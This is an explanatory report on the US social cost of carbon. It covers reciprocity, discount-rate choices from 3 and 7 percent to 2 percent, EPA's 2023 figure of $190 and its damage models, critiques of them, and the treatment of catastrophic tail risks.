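Reciprocity can change the domestic result. If each ton the United States cuts leads other countries to cut r tons that they would otherwise have emitted, Americans gain $5 × (1 + r). The rule breaks even for them when r is 3. For $50 a ton to be the right value on purely national grounds, r has to reach 9, or about 6 with EPA's share of 14 percent instead of 10. Leakage has the opposite effect. If a fifth of a ton moves abroad for every ton cut at home, the domestic benefit falls from $5 to $4.

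Altruism could also make the rule break even. The rule is worth $20 to Americans if they value a dollar of harm to foreigners at about 33 cents. Using the full global figure means valuing that harm at the full dollar. Many people hold that view on moral grounds, but few governments spend money that way.

A value of 6 for r is roughly what proportional matching would produce, though it sounds high. In 2017 the United States emitted about a seventh of the world's carbon dioxide. If every other country had matched US cuts percent for percent, each ton cut in the United States would have led to cuts of about six tons elsewhere.

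It is much less certain that anything like this happens. Guivarch and colleagues point to the Paris Agreement of December 2015, in which 195 countries adopted a common temperature goal. The agreement shows that governments can coordinate, but each country sets its own contribution. It does not show how much any of them cut because of American policy, let alone because of the social cost of carbon used in American regulatory analyses. Resources for the Future notes that countries have an incentive to free ride on one another's cuts, which makes reciprocity difficult to ensure. GAO found that Canada and Germany also value emissions by the damage they do, but each may have had its own reasons.

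The US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement offers a rough test of reciprocity. President Trump announced it in June 2017, and no other country left before the United States rejoined in February 2021. If reciprocity were strong, we would expect some retreat elsewhere. But countries can remain in the agreement and still do less than they would have done, and the United States was formally out for less than four months. The evidence is too thin to support an r of 6 or 9, or to show that r is zero. An agency that wanted to rely on reciprocity would do better to state its assumed r and show the result, as Fraas and Lutter propose, than to choose between $7 and $50 without stating the assumption.

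## The discount rate: why 7, 3 and 2 percent give such different answers

Counting only harm inside the United States cut the official value of a ton of carbon dioxide from $50 to $7. Raising the discount rate from 3 to 7 percent cut it again, to about $1. Discounting matters this much because the harm from each ton is spread over such a long time. GAO notes that most of the warming lasts well over a thousand years.

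### Present value

To convert a future harm into a present value, analysts divide it by one plus the discount rate, once for every year of delay. For a harm of D dollars that occurs t years from now, at a discount rate of r:

PV = D / (1 + r)^t

At a discount rate of 2 percent, $1,000 of harm in 100 years has a present value of $138, which is $1,000 divided by 1.02 to the 100th power (about 7.24). The table gives present values for other delays and rates. All the rates are "real", meaning that they apply to sums already adjusted for inflation.

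| Years until $1,000 of harm | 2 percent | 3 percent | 7 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $820 | $744 | $508 |
| 50 | $372 | $228 | $34 |
| 100 | $138 | $52 | $1.15 |
| 200 | $19 | $2.71 | about a tenth of a cent |

The present value of a future harm halves with about every 10 years of delay at a 7 percent discount rate, every 23 years at 3 percent, and every 35 years at 2 percent. Moving from 7 to 2 percent therefore raises the present value of a harm 10 years away by about 60 percent, but multiplies that of a harm 100 years away by 120. An agency that uses 7 percent would not spend $2 today to prevent $1,000 of damage a century from now.

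### Where 3 and 7 percent come from

The 2003 version of Circular A-4 based both its rates on estimates of what people earned on their money. The budget office took 3 percent from the real return on long-term government debt over the previous 30 years. Savers who accept that return are in effect trading a dollar of consumption now for $1.03 next year, so the office used it as the rate at which society discounts future consumption. The 7 percent rate estimated the average pre-tax return on private capital, including real estate and small businesses. The office intended it for rules that mainly displace private investment, reasoning that a dollar taken from a business costs society whatever the business would have earned with it.

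Under the circular, agencies should report net benefits at both rates. EPA (2019) gave this instruction as its reason for using both in its analysis of the Affordable Clean Energy rule, which replaced the Clean Power Plan. It valued the rule's domestic climate benefits in 2030 at $81 million with a 3 percent rate and $14 million with a 7 percent rate. At 7 percent, EPA put the American share of the damage at about 19 percent, so even its global SCC would have been only about $5 a ton. Raising the rate from 3 to 7 percent therefore shrinks the SCC by roughly as much as counting only domestic damage did.

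In addition to these two rates, the 2003 text allowed agencies to test a lower positive rate for rules with important effects across generations. It acknowledged that future citizens cannot take part in choices that affect them.

Government economists already thought the rates were out of date. In January 2017, two months before President Trump sent agencies back to the circular, the Council of Economic Advisers (2017) wrote that both the economy and the theory of discounting had changed since the budget office set the rates. According to the Congressional Research Service, the National Academies found that same month that the 2003 guidance did not adequately address long time periods or uncertainty about the discount rate.

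### The Ramsey formula

A return on bonds does not explain why a future dollar should count for less. Economists usually answer that question with a formula based on work by the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey in 1928:

r = ρ + η × g

- ρ (rho) is the pure rate of time preference, the yearly percentage by which well-being counts for less merely because it comes later.
- g is the yearly growth in consumption per person.
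- η (eta) measures how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. If η is higher, its value falls faster.

The second term, η × g, reflects economic growth rather than impatience. If our descendants are richer than we are, a dollar of damage will hurt them less than it would hurt us, just as a $100 fine hurts a millionaire less than a cleaner.

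For its 2023 estimates, EPA set ρ at 0.2 percent and η at 1.24 to represent a discount rate of about 2 percent. With growth of 1.5 percent a year, the formula gives 0.2 + 1.24 × 1.5, or 2.06 percent. After a century, people would be about 4.4 times as rich. That increase in wealth alone reduces $1,000 of damage a century from now to about $158 in today's terms, and pure time preference lowers it further to about $130. Nearly all the discounting therefore comes from the expectation that future people will be richer.

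The formula also ties the discount rate to economic growth. If growth were only 0.5 percent a year, the rate would be about 0.8 percent. If consumption per person shrank by 0.5 percent a year, the rate would be negative, and a future dollar of damage would count for more than a present one. Some of EPA's simulations include years like this.

### The 2 percent default of 2023

The revised circular of November 2023 set a default rate of 2 percent. In its appendix, the budget office essentially repeated the 2003 calculation with newer data (OMB 2023). The yield on 10-year Treasury securities, after inflation, had averaged 1.7 percent a year from 1993 to 2022. The office added 0.3 percentage points to switch from the consumer price index to a broader measure of inflation, for a total of 2.0 percent.

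Xie's *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4* notes that the draft circular of April 2023 had a default rate of 1.7 percent. At that rate, $1,000 of harm in 100 years is worth $185 today, a third more than at the final version's 2 percent.

Depending on how EPA measured expected inflation, the average real yield on the same bonds was between 1.55 and 1.98 percent for 1991 to 2020, and between 2.12 and 2.80 percent for 1973 to 2020. For 2011 to 2020 it was 0.2 percent. The right period to use depends on whether low interest rates will last, and EPA relied on research that suggests they will. It also cited three surveys of economists, each with a median answer of 2 percent, and a study of very long property leases in Britain and Singapore that implied a rate of 2.6 percent for payments 100 years away. The lease study treats 2.6 percent as an upper limit for a safe rate because housing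 is a risky asset.

EPA chose three starting rates of 1.5, 2 and 2.5 percent, and this change explains part of the rise in the official SCC to $190. The evidence for a rate near 2 percent is fairly strong if the aim is to measure what savers earn on safe assets. The surveys provide weaker evidence, because an economist asked for the "appropriate" rate may be giving an ethical opinion.

### Why uncertainty lowers the long-run rate

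The 2023 circular also told agencies to use lower rates for the more distant future. Lower rates result from averaging present values when the right rate is uncertain. Suppose the true rate will be either 1 percent or 3 percent forever, with equal probability. A harm of $1,000 in 100 years is then worth either $370 or $52 today, an average of $211. The single rate that gives $211 is about 1.6 percent, below the 2 percent midpoint. For a harm 200 years away, the equivalent rate is about 1.3 percent. The more distant the harm, the less the 3 percent case adds to the average, so the equivalent rate moves closer to 1 percent.

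OMB applied this reasoning by simulating 100,000 possible paths for interest rates. Its schedule stayed at 2 percent until 2079 and then fell in steps to 1.1 percent for the years 2164 to 2172. Under this schedule, $1,000 of harm 150 years from now is worth about $79 today. A constant 2 percent would make it $51, and a constant 7 percent would make it 4 cents. In its announcement, which the American Economic Association reproduced, OMB called uncertainty about long-run rates a compelling reason for the decline. Germany's official carbon values also use a declining rate, according to Resources, the magazine of Resources for the Future.

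EPA reached a similar result with a different method. It used the Ramsey formula in every simulation, so the discount rate in each possible future depended on that future's economic growth. Damage in a poor future therefore counted for more than the same damage in a rich one. This method also accounts for the relationship between climate damage and growth, which a fixed schedule leaves out. The SCC should be lower if damage tends to be largest when the economy has grown most, because the people who suffer it will be better able to bear it, and higher if damage tends to be largest when the economy has grown least.

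### Nordhaus against Stern

The Ramsey formula takes ρ and η as inputs, and economists disagree about how to choose them. One school infers their values from markets, and another derives them from ethics.

The argument for discounting at market rates is that the government could invest the money instead. Suppose it can either spend $100 now to prevent $500 of harm in 100 years, or invest the $100 at 3 percent in a fund for future people. The fund would grow to about $1,900, so they would be better off with it than with the prevention. A project that earns less than the market rate therefore seems to be a poor way of helping them. But as EPA acknowledges, there is no assurance that anyone will set up such a fund. Societies do leave their descendants knowledge, roads and machinery, which may serve as a kind of compensation, though it may not reach the people whom climate change harms.

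The ethical school objects that markets record the choices of people alive today, not those of the people who will suffer most of the damage. Ramsey himself thought it "ethically indefensible" to give the well-being of later generations less weight because it comes later. At a pure time preference of 1.5 percent a year, the well-being of someone alive 100 years from now would count for less than a quarter as much as ours.

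The two schools disagreed publicly over the Stern Review, a 2006 report on the economics of climate change that Nicholas Stern led for the British government. Stern called for large and immediate cuts in emissions. He set ρ at 0.1 percent, solely to allow for the chance of human extinction, and η at 1. With growth of 1.3 percent, this gave a discount rate of 1.4 percent, which *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) describes as much lower than the rates in traditional climate models.

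William Nordhaus, who built the DICE model, replied within weeks. In *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2006) argued that Stern's call for urgent cuts depended decisively on "a near-zero social discount rate." He thought the conclusion would not hold under assumptions in line with market interest rates.

Some of the public argument mistook Stern's near-zero pure time preference for a near-zero discount rate on money. Quiggin (2006), in *Reviewing the Stern Review again*, complained that a New York Times article had made this mistake. At a discount rate of 0.1 percent, $1,000 of harm in 100 years would be worth $905 today, compared with $249 at Stern's actual rate of 1.4 percent. Nordhaus (2007), in *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, described the assumption more exactly, as a near-zero time discount rate "combined with a specific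 utility function", which here means the choice of η.

Nordhaus also offered a thought experiment, quoted in the Cato Institute's *Nordhaus vs. Stern*, in which scientists discover a "wrinkle" in the climate that will cost 0.01 percent of world output every year from 2200 onward. On Stern's assumptions, removing it would be worth about $7 trillion today, or 15 percent of a year's world consumption. Nordhaus called this "completely absurd."

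The sum is so large because the loss grows with the economy. With η at 1, this growth cancels the growth part of the discount rate, so only the 0.1 percent rate of time preference reduces the value of future losses, which never end. At a constant 5 percent discount rate, with the economy growing at 1.3 percent, removing the wrinkle would be worth only a little over $100 million. The example is a good reason to be wary of using near-zero time preference over an unlimited future. It is a weaker objection to the official SCC, because the government's models stop at 2300 and the wrinkle's first century of losses makes up only about a tenth of the total.

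Since 2006, market evidence has moved toward Stern's number. Using interest rates, with no appeal to ethics, EPA fitted the Ramsey formula to its lowest starting rate of 1.5 percent and got a ρ of 0.01 percent and an η of 1.02, very close to Stern's values. This doesn't prove that Stern was right about what we owe to future generations. If bond yields rose again, an economist who follows markets would raise the rate, but Stern would have no reason to. Still, market rates no longer automatically support a high discount rate, unless "the market rate" means the return on private capital.

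### Displaced investment and the case for 7 percent

Some economists think the discount rate should reflect what capital could earn elsewhere. Zerbe (2013), in *What Should Be the Return On Public-Sector Investment?*, asks why a society with limited capital should accept projects that yield 2 percent when others yield 7. Burgess (2018), in *The Appropriate Measure of the Social Discount Rate*, proposes a weighted average of the returns on the investment that a policy displaces, the consumption that people postpone, and extra funds from abroad. For the United States he gets about 7 percent and finds no long-run decline over the past half century, so on this view the fall in bond yields is no reason to lower the rate.

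If a business reinvested $100 at 7 percent for a century, it would end up with almost $87,000. On this view, a climate rule that cost $100 would have to prevent at least that much damage a century from now to be worthwhile. The weak point is the assumption that all returns are reinvested. Owners spend part of their returns, governments tax and spend another part, and no one is obliged to pass the rest on to the people climate change will harm.

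Critics of the 7 percent rate agree that displaced investment is a real cost, but they object to counting it through a high discount rate. Investment is displaced when firms pay for a rule, but the 7 percent rate also reduces the rule's benefits, especially the later ones. Analysts can instead multiply costs that fall on investment by a factor called the "shadow price of capital", then discount all costs and benefits at the consumption rate. Newell, Pizer and Prest (2022), in *The Shadow Price of Capital*, propose a factor of 1.1, with a reasonable range up to 1.2.

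Suppose a rule costs $100 today, all of it taken from investment, and prevents $1,000 of harm in 100 years. At 7 percent, the benefit is worth $1.15 today, so the rule fails. At 2 percent with a shadow price of 1.1, the cost rises to $110 but the benefit is worth $138, so the rule passes, as it would with a shadow price of 1.2. At 3 percent, the benefit is worth $52 and the rule fails, so using a shadow price does not guarantee that climate rules will pass.

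The critics have the stronger argument when effects last for generations. A 7 percent rate may be a tolerable shortcut for a rule whose costs and benefits both arrive within a few years, but over a century this modest allowance for lost investment compounds until nearly all the harm is ignored. Resources for the Future's *Updated Estimates of the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) notes that even the 2003 circular describes the shadow price as "the analytically preferred method." The 2023 revision of the circular dropped the 7 percent rate "to reflect advances in the economics literature," according to a summary by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell.

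### What evidence can settle

Economists can check bond yields to see whether savers still earn 3 percent on safe assets. They can also measure the return on private capital and, with more difficulty, study how much of a rule's cost comes out of investment. Better evidence on that share would narrow the disagreement between Burgess and his critics. Growth over the next century is also a factual question, but no one will know the answer in time to use it.

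No data can show how much the well-being of a person born in 2150 should count today, or how a loss to a rich generation compares with the same loss to a poor one. How people save and take risks reveals their own preferences, but a government still has to decide whether those preferences should govern how it treats other people. In a Competitive Enterprise Institute comment on the draft circular, Broughel (2023) accuses the budget office of hiding this decision behind market data. He calls the use of the 3 percent rate "a worst practice" because it made an ethical question look like a scientific one, and Stern agrees with him on that point.

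A change in the discount rate can therefore only partly count as a response to new evidence. If the government has already decided to follow the yield on its bonds, the move from 3 to 2 percent was mostly such a response. Choosing between that yield and the return on capital is partly a technical question about displaced investment. Following markets at all is a policy choice, and both the 2003 and 2023 circulars depend on it.

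### The return to the 2003 text

On January 31, 2025, President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke the 2023 circular and its appendix and to reinstate the text of September 17, 2003. He had already told agencies to use the 2003 text for greenhouse gas estimates, and this order extended that to regulatory analysis in general. The instruction is one clause of an order (Federal Register, 2025) that mainly requires agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal whenever they propose a new one. The order contains no argument about interest rates or future generations. It also ended the plan to update the default rate every three years from 2026.

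Burgess's argument offers some support for bringing back 7 percent. Three percent is harder to defend, because the budget office based it on bond yields from 1973 to 2002, and much the same calculation for 1993 to 2022 gives 2 percent. An agency could still use 2 percent under the restored text, at least as a sensitivity test for a rule with effects across generations.

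## Damage estimates and the 2023 rise to $190

President Biden reversed the 2017 changes on his first day in office. *Executive Order 13990* (2021) revived the interagency working group (IWG) and said that counting damage abroad was essential. The group had 30 days to publish interim values, which agencies "shall use" until it issued final ones, due by January 2022.

In February 2021 the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases adjusted its 2016 figures for inflation, which gave $51 for a ton emitted in 2020. The damage functions still came from versions of DICE, PAGE and FUND that were about a decade old. The return from $7 to $51 was therefore a policy change, like the earlier fall.

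The group never issued final values. It was already behind schedule in January 2022, when it asked for nominations of peer reviewers, according to E&E News' *How EPA beat the White House on estimating climate damage*. EPA, a member of the group, published a draft of its own estimates that November, when the group was almost a year late.

### What the National Academies recommended

The order directed the IWG to consider the National Academies' January 2017 advice, and EPA's estimates follow much of it. The Academies mainly proposed building each of the four steps of the calculation as a separate module, so that specialists in each field could review and update one part without rebuilding the rest. DICE, PAGE and FUND each handled all four steps in their own way, so one economist's revisions to PAGE could account for most of the 2013 increase.

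The Academies recommended using statistics and expert judgment to estimate probabilities for future population, income and emissions. They also recommended a simple climate model that matched current science, and damage functions based on recent research into farming, deaths, coasts and energy demand. They favored an approach to discounting like the Ramsey formula.

They suggested an update about every five years, but ten years separated the 2013 revision from EPA's. A fixed cycle would also have helped politically, because a scheduled revision is harder to dismiss as the work of whichever party holds the White House.

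### How EPA calculated the new values

The IWG had used five scenarios for the world economy and weighted them equally. EPA replaced them with projections from Resources for the Future, which assign probabilities to different paths for population, income and emissions up to 2300. These projections account for the likelihood that governments will adopt further climate policies.

A small climate model called FaIR then converted emissions into warming. FaIR approximates much larger models but is simple enough to run thousands of times. EPA fed the results into three damage functions and discounted the damage at three rates, which start near 1.5, 2 and 2.5 percent and then vary with economic growth. This produced nine sets of 10,000 estimates. For each discount rate, EPA averaged the results of the three damage functions with equal weights.

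The table shows the values for a ton emitted in 2020, in 2020 dollars.

| Damage function | 2.5% | 2% | 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSCIM | $110 | $190 | $330 |
| GIVE | $120 | $190 | $310 |
| Howard and Sterner | $120 | $200 | $370 |
| EPA's average | $120 | $190 | $340 |

### Three ways to measure damage

DSCIM, built by the Climate Impact Lab research consortium, divides the world into nearly 25,000 regions. Its developers start with historical records. To estimate deaths from heat and cold, they compared hot and cool years in the same places, using mortality data from 40 countries with 38 percent of the world's population. They then compared places with different climates and incomes to see how far people adapt, for example by buying air conditioners. DSCIM also covers energy use, working hours, six staple crops and rising seas.

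The GIVE model, from Resources for the Future and its collaborators, estimates damages country by country for deaths, energy, farming and coasts. It relies more on pooling earlier research. Its farming component, for example, combines about 1,000 estimates of crop yields from 55 studies with a model of world trade, so that a bad harvest in one country changes prices and planting in others.

The third damage function, by the economists Peter Howard and Thomas Sterner, is a statistical summary of older research. They found 35 suitable studies of total climate damage, dropped 15 that duplicated others, and used the remaining 20 to estimate a single relationship between warming and economic loss. EPA included this function because DSCIM and GIVE cover so few kinds of damage.

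The three totals are very close, but the mix of damages differs between DSCIM and GIVE. EPA broke down both models' estimates for a ton emitted in 2030 at the 2 percent discount rate.

| Type of damage | DSCIM | GIVE |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | $179 | $104 |
| Farming | $4 | $103 |
| Working hours | $47 | not included |
| Energy | −$4 | $10 |
| Coasts | $3 | $2 |
| Total | $233 | $219 |

DSCIM's categories add up to slightly less than its published total. GIVE's estimate of the damage to farming is about 25 times DSCIM's. Adding up the higher figure in every row would give about $340 a ton, while adding up the lower figures, with working hours at zero, would give about $106. The two totals agree partly because these disagreements happen to cancel out, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

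Deaths make up about half of GIVE's total and three-quarters of DSCIM's, so the result depends heavily on how EPA values them. EPA used its normal value of a statistical life, about $10 million, for Americans and scaled it in proportion to income for other countries. A death in a country with a tenth of US income per person therefore counts for about $1 million. This is standard economics if the aim is to measure what people would pay to reduce their own risks. A government that valued every death equally would get a much higher SCC from the same research.

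The coastal figures are tiny because both models assume that every stretch of coast gets the cheapest defense, chosen with perfect knowledge of future sea levels. EPA calls this assumption optimistic. The estimates also leave out most damage from storms, floods and drought, and most of the effects of climate tipping points.

### How much of the rise came from research

The IWG and EPA both published values for 2030 emissions at a 2.5 percent discount rate, which allows a rough split between the effects of the new modeling and the lower discount rate. The Congressional Research Service gives these values as $89 and $140, in 2020 dollars. The 57 percent increase comes mainly from the new modeling. Lowering EPA's discount rate to 2 percent raises its value by another 64 percent, to $230, with no change in the evidence about climate damage.

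The IWG's central value for 2030, however, used a 3 percent rate and was only $62. The increase from $62 to $89 also came from discounting. Over the full increase from $62 to $230, lower discount rates multiplied the figure by about 2.4, and everything else multiplied it by about 1.6.

EPA also splits the rise for 2020 emissions, using a recalculation that New York State's environmental agency published. Lowering the constant discount rate from 3 percent to 2 percent in the old models raises the estimate from $51 to $121, and the remaining changes bring it to $190. The discount rate again multiplies the estimate by about 2.4, and the other changes by about 1.6. In dollars, however, the discount rate accounts for half the rise here, compared with about 70 percent in the split for 2030. The dollar shares depend on which change is applied first, because each change multiplies the effect of the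 other.

On these multipliers, the official figure would have risen from $51 to about $80 if EPA had kept a 3 percent discount rate and updated everything else. A published run of the GIVE model with a starting discount rate of 3 percent also gives $80.

The multiplier of 1.6 reflects more than new research, because EPA also replaced the IWG's constant discount rates with rates that vary with economic growth. In *Calculating the “Social Cost of Carbon” with the GIVE Model* (2025), Frei, Dayaratna and Gae of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, ran GIVE with constant rates. Their results for 2020 emissions show how much the discounting method affects the estimate.

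| Models | Discount rate | SCC |
|---|---|---|
| DICE, PAGE and FUND | constant 3% | $51 |
| DICE, PAGE and FUND | constant 2% | $121 |
| GIVE | constant 3% | $129 |
| GIVE | constant 2% | $697 |
| GIVE | near 3% at first, varies with growth | $80 |
| GIVE | near 2% at first, varies with growth | $190 |

At a constant 2 percent discount rate, the standard deviation is in the thousands of dollars, so the average seems to depend on a small number of extreme runs. This is probably because some simulated futures are extraordinarily rich, which makes damage in dollars enormous. A constant rate discounts that damage no more than damage in a poor future, whereas EPA's method discounts it much more heavily. So EPA's new discounting method lowered the estimate, although its lower starting rate raised it.

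The new damage functions contributed less to the rise than the public argument about them might suggest. When GIVE's developers replaced the damage function from a 2016 version of DICE with their own and kept everything else the same, the SCC rose by about a fifth, from $152 to $185, at a starting discount rate of 2 percent.

Some of EPA's changes pushed its estimates down. For methane, the old models give about $1,500 a ton at a 3 percent discount rate and $2,700 at a constant 2 percent, but EPA's central value was $1,600. Its other changes must therefore have cut the methane value by around 40 percent. EPA first used the new estimates in the main analysis of a December 2023 rule on oil and gas facilities, which had methane as a main target (EPA 2023). An agency that wanted only to inflate that rule's benefits would be very unlikely to have made those other changes.

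### A figure that bound only EPA

EPA's $190 estimate never became a government-wide value. On December 22, 2023, three weeks after EPA announced the final estimates, the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases (2023) sent agencies a three-paragraph memorandum. The group noted that research had advanced since the studies behind the interim values, and told agencies to "use their professional judgment" in choosing estimates. The memorandum did not mention $190 or EPA's report.

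Agencies could therefore use the interim $51, EPA's $190 or, on a literal reading, another estimate they thought better. E&E News (2024) reported that this let agencies across the government use EPA's figures in budgeting and purchasing as well as in rules. President Biden had approved such wider uses of the SCC, according to a White House fact sheet. But permitting agencies to use a figure is much weaker than requiring them to, as the 2021 order did with the words "shall use."

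JD Supra's *Each Federal Agency Should Use Its Judgment in Determining the Social Cost*, a lawyer's commentary, asks why an administration that believed EPA's estimate didn't adopt it for the whole government. The lawyer thought EPA's number was closer to the truth than the old one. The complaint is strong because the government had created the IWG in 2009 to stop agencies from valuing the same ton differently. The memorandum again allowed two agencies to use values that differed by a factor of almost four.

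### The peer reviewers' verdict

EPA asked seven outside experts to review its draft, and all of them made supportive comments. The economist Maureen Cropper called it "a huge advance," and another economist, Catherine Kling, called it "a much-needed improvement."

They also had substantial criticisms. Karen Fisher-Vanden, also an economist, wrote that the omitted feedbacks and interactions could raise or lower the estimates. She found it unsatisfying that EPA kept justifying its choices by citing the National Academies' advice. She noted that some of the people who wrote that advice had gone on to produce the new estimates, and that a different group might have taken a different approach. She added that, judging from the public comments she had read, some experts felt shut out.

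Fisher-Vanden's point about overlapping membership also applies to the review. Chris Forest, a climate scientist who praised the update as a significant step, noted in his comments that he had served on the Academies' committee. The overlap doesn't show that the estimates are wrong, and some is hard to avoid in such a small field. But the review was more a test of how well EPA had carried out the Academies' plan than of the plan itself.

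Kling said the draft did not document much of the analysis well enough for a careful technical review. She also objected to describing the estimates as "conservative," because cost-benefit analysis needs the best estimate of average harm, not a deliberately low one. She urged EPA to say early on that its estimates were incomplete, so the next revision would not look "politically motivated."

In its replies, EPA agreed to drop the word "conservative," explain the omissions more fully and refer readers to the underlying studies. It did not change its core method between the draft and the final report, saying that most of the comments asked for clearer explanations or longer-term research.

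### Are the damage functions arbitrary?

The economist Robert Pindyck, whom critics of the IWG had quoted in 2013, argued that modelers had little theory or data behind their choice of damage functions. DSCIM partly addresses this criticism. Its estimate of how many people die on a very hot day comes from death records, and other researchers can check it against new records. The developers tested the model against data from India that they had not used to build the main estimate, and it underpredicted the effect of heat there.

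The answer is less convincing for the distant future. EPA acknowledges that damage functions must extrapolate beyond the temperatures and places researchers have studied. DSCIM's damage estimates run to 2300, but its mortality records end around 2010 and can't show how people in 2200 will cope with a climate nobody has yet lived in.

According to EPA, Pindyck has consistently supported updating the official estimates. He surveyed several hundred experts in climate science and economics, whose average estimate was around $200 a ton. That is close to EPA's figure but adds little independent support for it, since many of these experts would have known the published estimates.

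### Heritage's reruns

Frei and colleagues argue that the GIVE model is too sensitive to its assumptions to guide policy. When they left out damage after 2150, the SCC for a ton emitted in 2030 fell from $219 to $127 at EPA's 2 percent rate. When they instead used a much lower estimate of climate sensitivity, it fell to $80.

Two of the same analysts later ran similar tests on DSCIM in *Social Cost of Carbon: DSCIM's Unreliable Foundations* (Gae and Dayaratna 2025). They start from a value of $191 for emissions in 2020 at a 2 percent discount rate. The value drops to $64 if they exclude damage after 2150, and to $79 and $14 if they use two published estimates of lower climate sensitivity.

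The results for 2150 are the most useful part of this work because they imply that about two-thirds of DSCIM's central value comes from damage after that year, the period for which the model has the least evidence. But cutting the calculation off in 2150 is a poor response to that uncertainty, because it implausibly assumes that the harm will be zero from 2151 on.

The tests of climate sensitivity are weaker. EPA's median value is 2.95°C, almost the same as the 3°C that the IWG used in 2010 and well inside the range of 2 to 5°C that the UN's climate panel considers likely. Heritage's analysts argue that climate models have predicted too much warming and that the true value is probably near the bottom of that range, so they tested only low estimates. A balanced test would also have included values above EPA's, which would have raised the SCC.

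Frei and colleagues accuse the Biden administration of choosing assumptions to get the number it wanted. Their calculations show that an official could do this, but not that anyone did. EPA took most of its approach from recommendations the Academies had published six years earlier. When Frei and colleagues ran GIVE themselves at the Obama-era discount rate of 3 percent, they got $129, far above the old $51.

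Gae and Dayaratna also report that when they asked EPA for the code to run DSCIM at other discount rates, EPA referred them to the outside group that had done the work on a high-performance computer. EPA published replication files for its own rates, but critics should be able to test an official value on assumptions the government did not choose. Kling's complaint about documentation suggests that Heritage was not the only one to find this difficult.

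### Recommendations from benefit-cost scholars

In *Seven Recommendations for Pricing Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, Fraas, Graham and colleagues (2023) accept much of EPA's modeling and focus on the value judgments around it. Five of the seven authors had signed the 2016 letter in favor of reporting domestic benefits. Fraas and colleagues calculate that, at a given discount rate, the highest of EPA's three damage functions gives an SCC only 9 to 19 percent above the lowest, while lowering the rate by one percentage point multiplies the SCC by 2.8. They are right that the discount rate changes the total most, but the small gap between the damage functions hides large disagreements over farming and deaths.

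The scholars ask EPA to publish the full distribution of its estimates and show how much of the damage falls on each generation. The generational breakdown would address the problem Heritage's reruns exposed, because an agency could show what share of a rule's benefits arrives after 2150 and readers could decide how much to trust it.

They also recommend returning for now to constant discount rates of 3 and 5 percent, alongside Ramsey rates that start at those levels, partly because they think central banks had pushed bond yields artificially low. Heritage calculates that GIVE would then produce values for 2020 emissions of $129 at the constant 3 percent rate and $28 at the constant 5 percent rate.

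Their first recommendation is to report domestic as well as global values, which they expect would reduce the "whipsawing" of climate analysis between administrations. EPA could have done this with its separate model of US impacts, which puts the damage from a ton emitted in 2030 at $37 within the 48 contiguous states, compared with the first Trump administration's $8 at a 3 percent discount rate. EPA left the $37 out of its main estimates because the figure omits many kinds of damage, including losses that reach Americans from abroad. The scholars reply that EPA uses global estimates with similar gaps. That is a fair reply about omitted damage in general, but it doesn't address losses from abroad, which a global figure at least partly includes.

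Publishing both values would have shown that the domestic figure had also risen more than fourfold, through some mixture of lower discount rates and wider coverage of damage. It would not have settled which value regulators should use to decide on a rule.

### Damage to growth, and research since 2023

EPA's estimates assume that climate damage does not permanently slow the economy. If a hot year cuts output by 1 percent and the economy then recovers, the loss is 1 percent of one year's output. But if warming lowers annual growth from 1.5 to 1.4 percent, people will be about 9 percent poorer after 100 years than they would have been.

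Some economists try to measure such effects by comparing countries' growth in warmer and cooler years. The results vary widely. In one study that EPA cites, which builds on earlier work by Marshall Burke and colleagues, estimates of the damage to the United States alone run from $9 to $332 a ton, depending on the growth equation, the scenario and the discount rate.

In the best-known recent study of this kind, published in Nature in 2024, Maximilian Kotz and two colleagues estimated that past emissions and those already on the way would leave world income 19 percent lower by mid-century than it would be without further climate change. Nature retracted the paper in December 2025, after other researchers found that faulty data from Uzbekistan had a large effect on the results. The retraction does not affect the $190, because EPA had finished its report before the study appeared. Burke and co-authors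 published a new paper on measuring climate damage in Nature in March 2026.

Evidence other than studies of growth also supports a figure well above $51. Richard Tol, whose FUND model had given the lowest values in the IWG's calculations, reviewed the published estimates in 2023. He found that they had risen more than fourfold in ten years, after allowing for inflation, the year of emissions and the discount rate. This makes it hard to argue that EPA's modeling was out of line with the research of its time. It does not prove that the true harm is four times as large, because published estimates can rise together if researchers borrow from one another.

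## How the estimates treat unlikely catastrophes

EPA's $190 estimate is an average over thousands of simulated futures, and one unlikely disaster can raise an average a great deal. Suppose a ton of carbon dioxide has a 99 percent chance of doing $10 of harm and a 1 percent chance of doing $10,000 of harm because it helps set off a catastrophe. The average harm is $9.90 plus $100, or about $110, and more than 90 percent of that comes from the 1 percent chance of catastrophe.

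Economists call such an outcome a tail risk, after the thin end of a probability curve. The average loss depends heavily on the probability of the catastrophe. In this example, the average is $60 if that probability is 0.5 percent and $210 if it is 2 percent. Many people would also pay more than the average loss to avoid the risk, which is why they buy insurance. An insurer can spread the cost of house fires over many customers, but the cost of a climate catastrophe is harder to spread because it would hit a large part of the world at once.

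### The 95th percentile and its limits

Under Circular A-4, agencies should generally assume that society is "risk neutral", meaning that it cares only about the average outcome. In 2010 the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon worried that people might pay extra to avoid unlikely disasters. It had no settled way to measure this, so it added the 95th percentile of its estimates, $65 per ton of carbon dioxide, as a fourth value.

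A 95th percentile is a poor measure of catastrophe. In the example above it is only $10, because 99% of outcomes are no worse than that. If the catastrophe did $10 million of harm instead of $10,000, the 95th percentile would still be $10, while the average would rise to about $100,000.

The fourth value also covered only the catastrophes the models included. FUND had none, and DICE included an average catastrophe loss in every run, so only PAGE had runs in which a catastrophe occurred. Averaged over the five scenarios, the 95th percentile was $113 in PAGE, $58 in DICE and about $35 in FUND.

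The assumed chance of catastrophe at 2.5°C of warming also differed, from 4 percent in DICE to near zero in PAGE. The IWG compared these figures with a survey of climate experts, who put the chance of crossing at least one major tipping point at 16 to 36 percent or more if the world warmed by about 2 to 4°C. A tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system shifts into a different state. Crossing one need not ruin the economy, so the survey does not show that either model was wrong.

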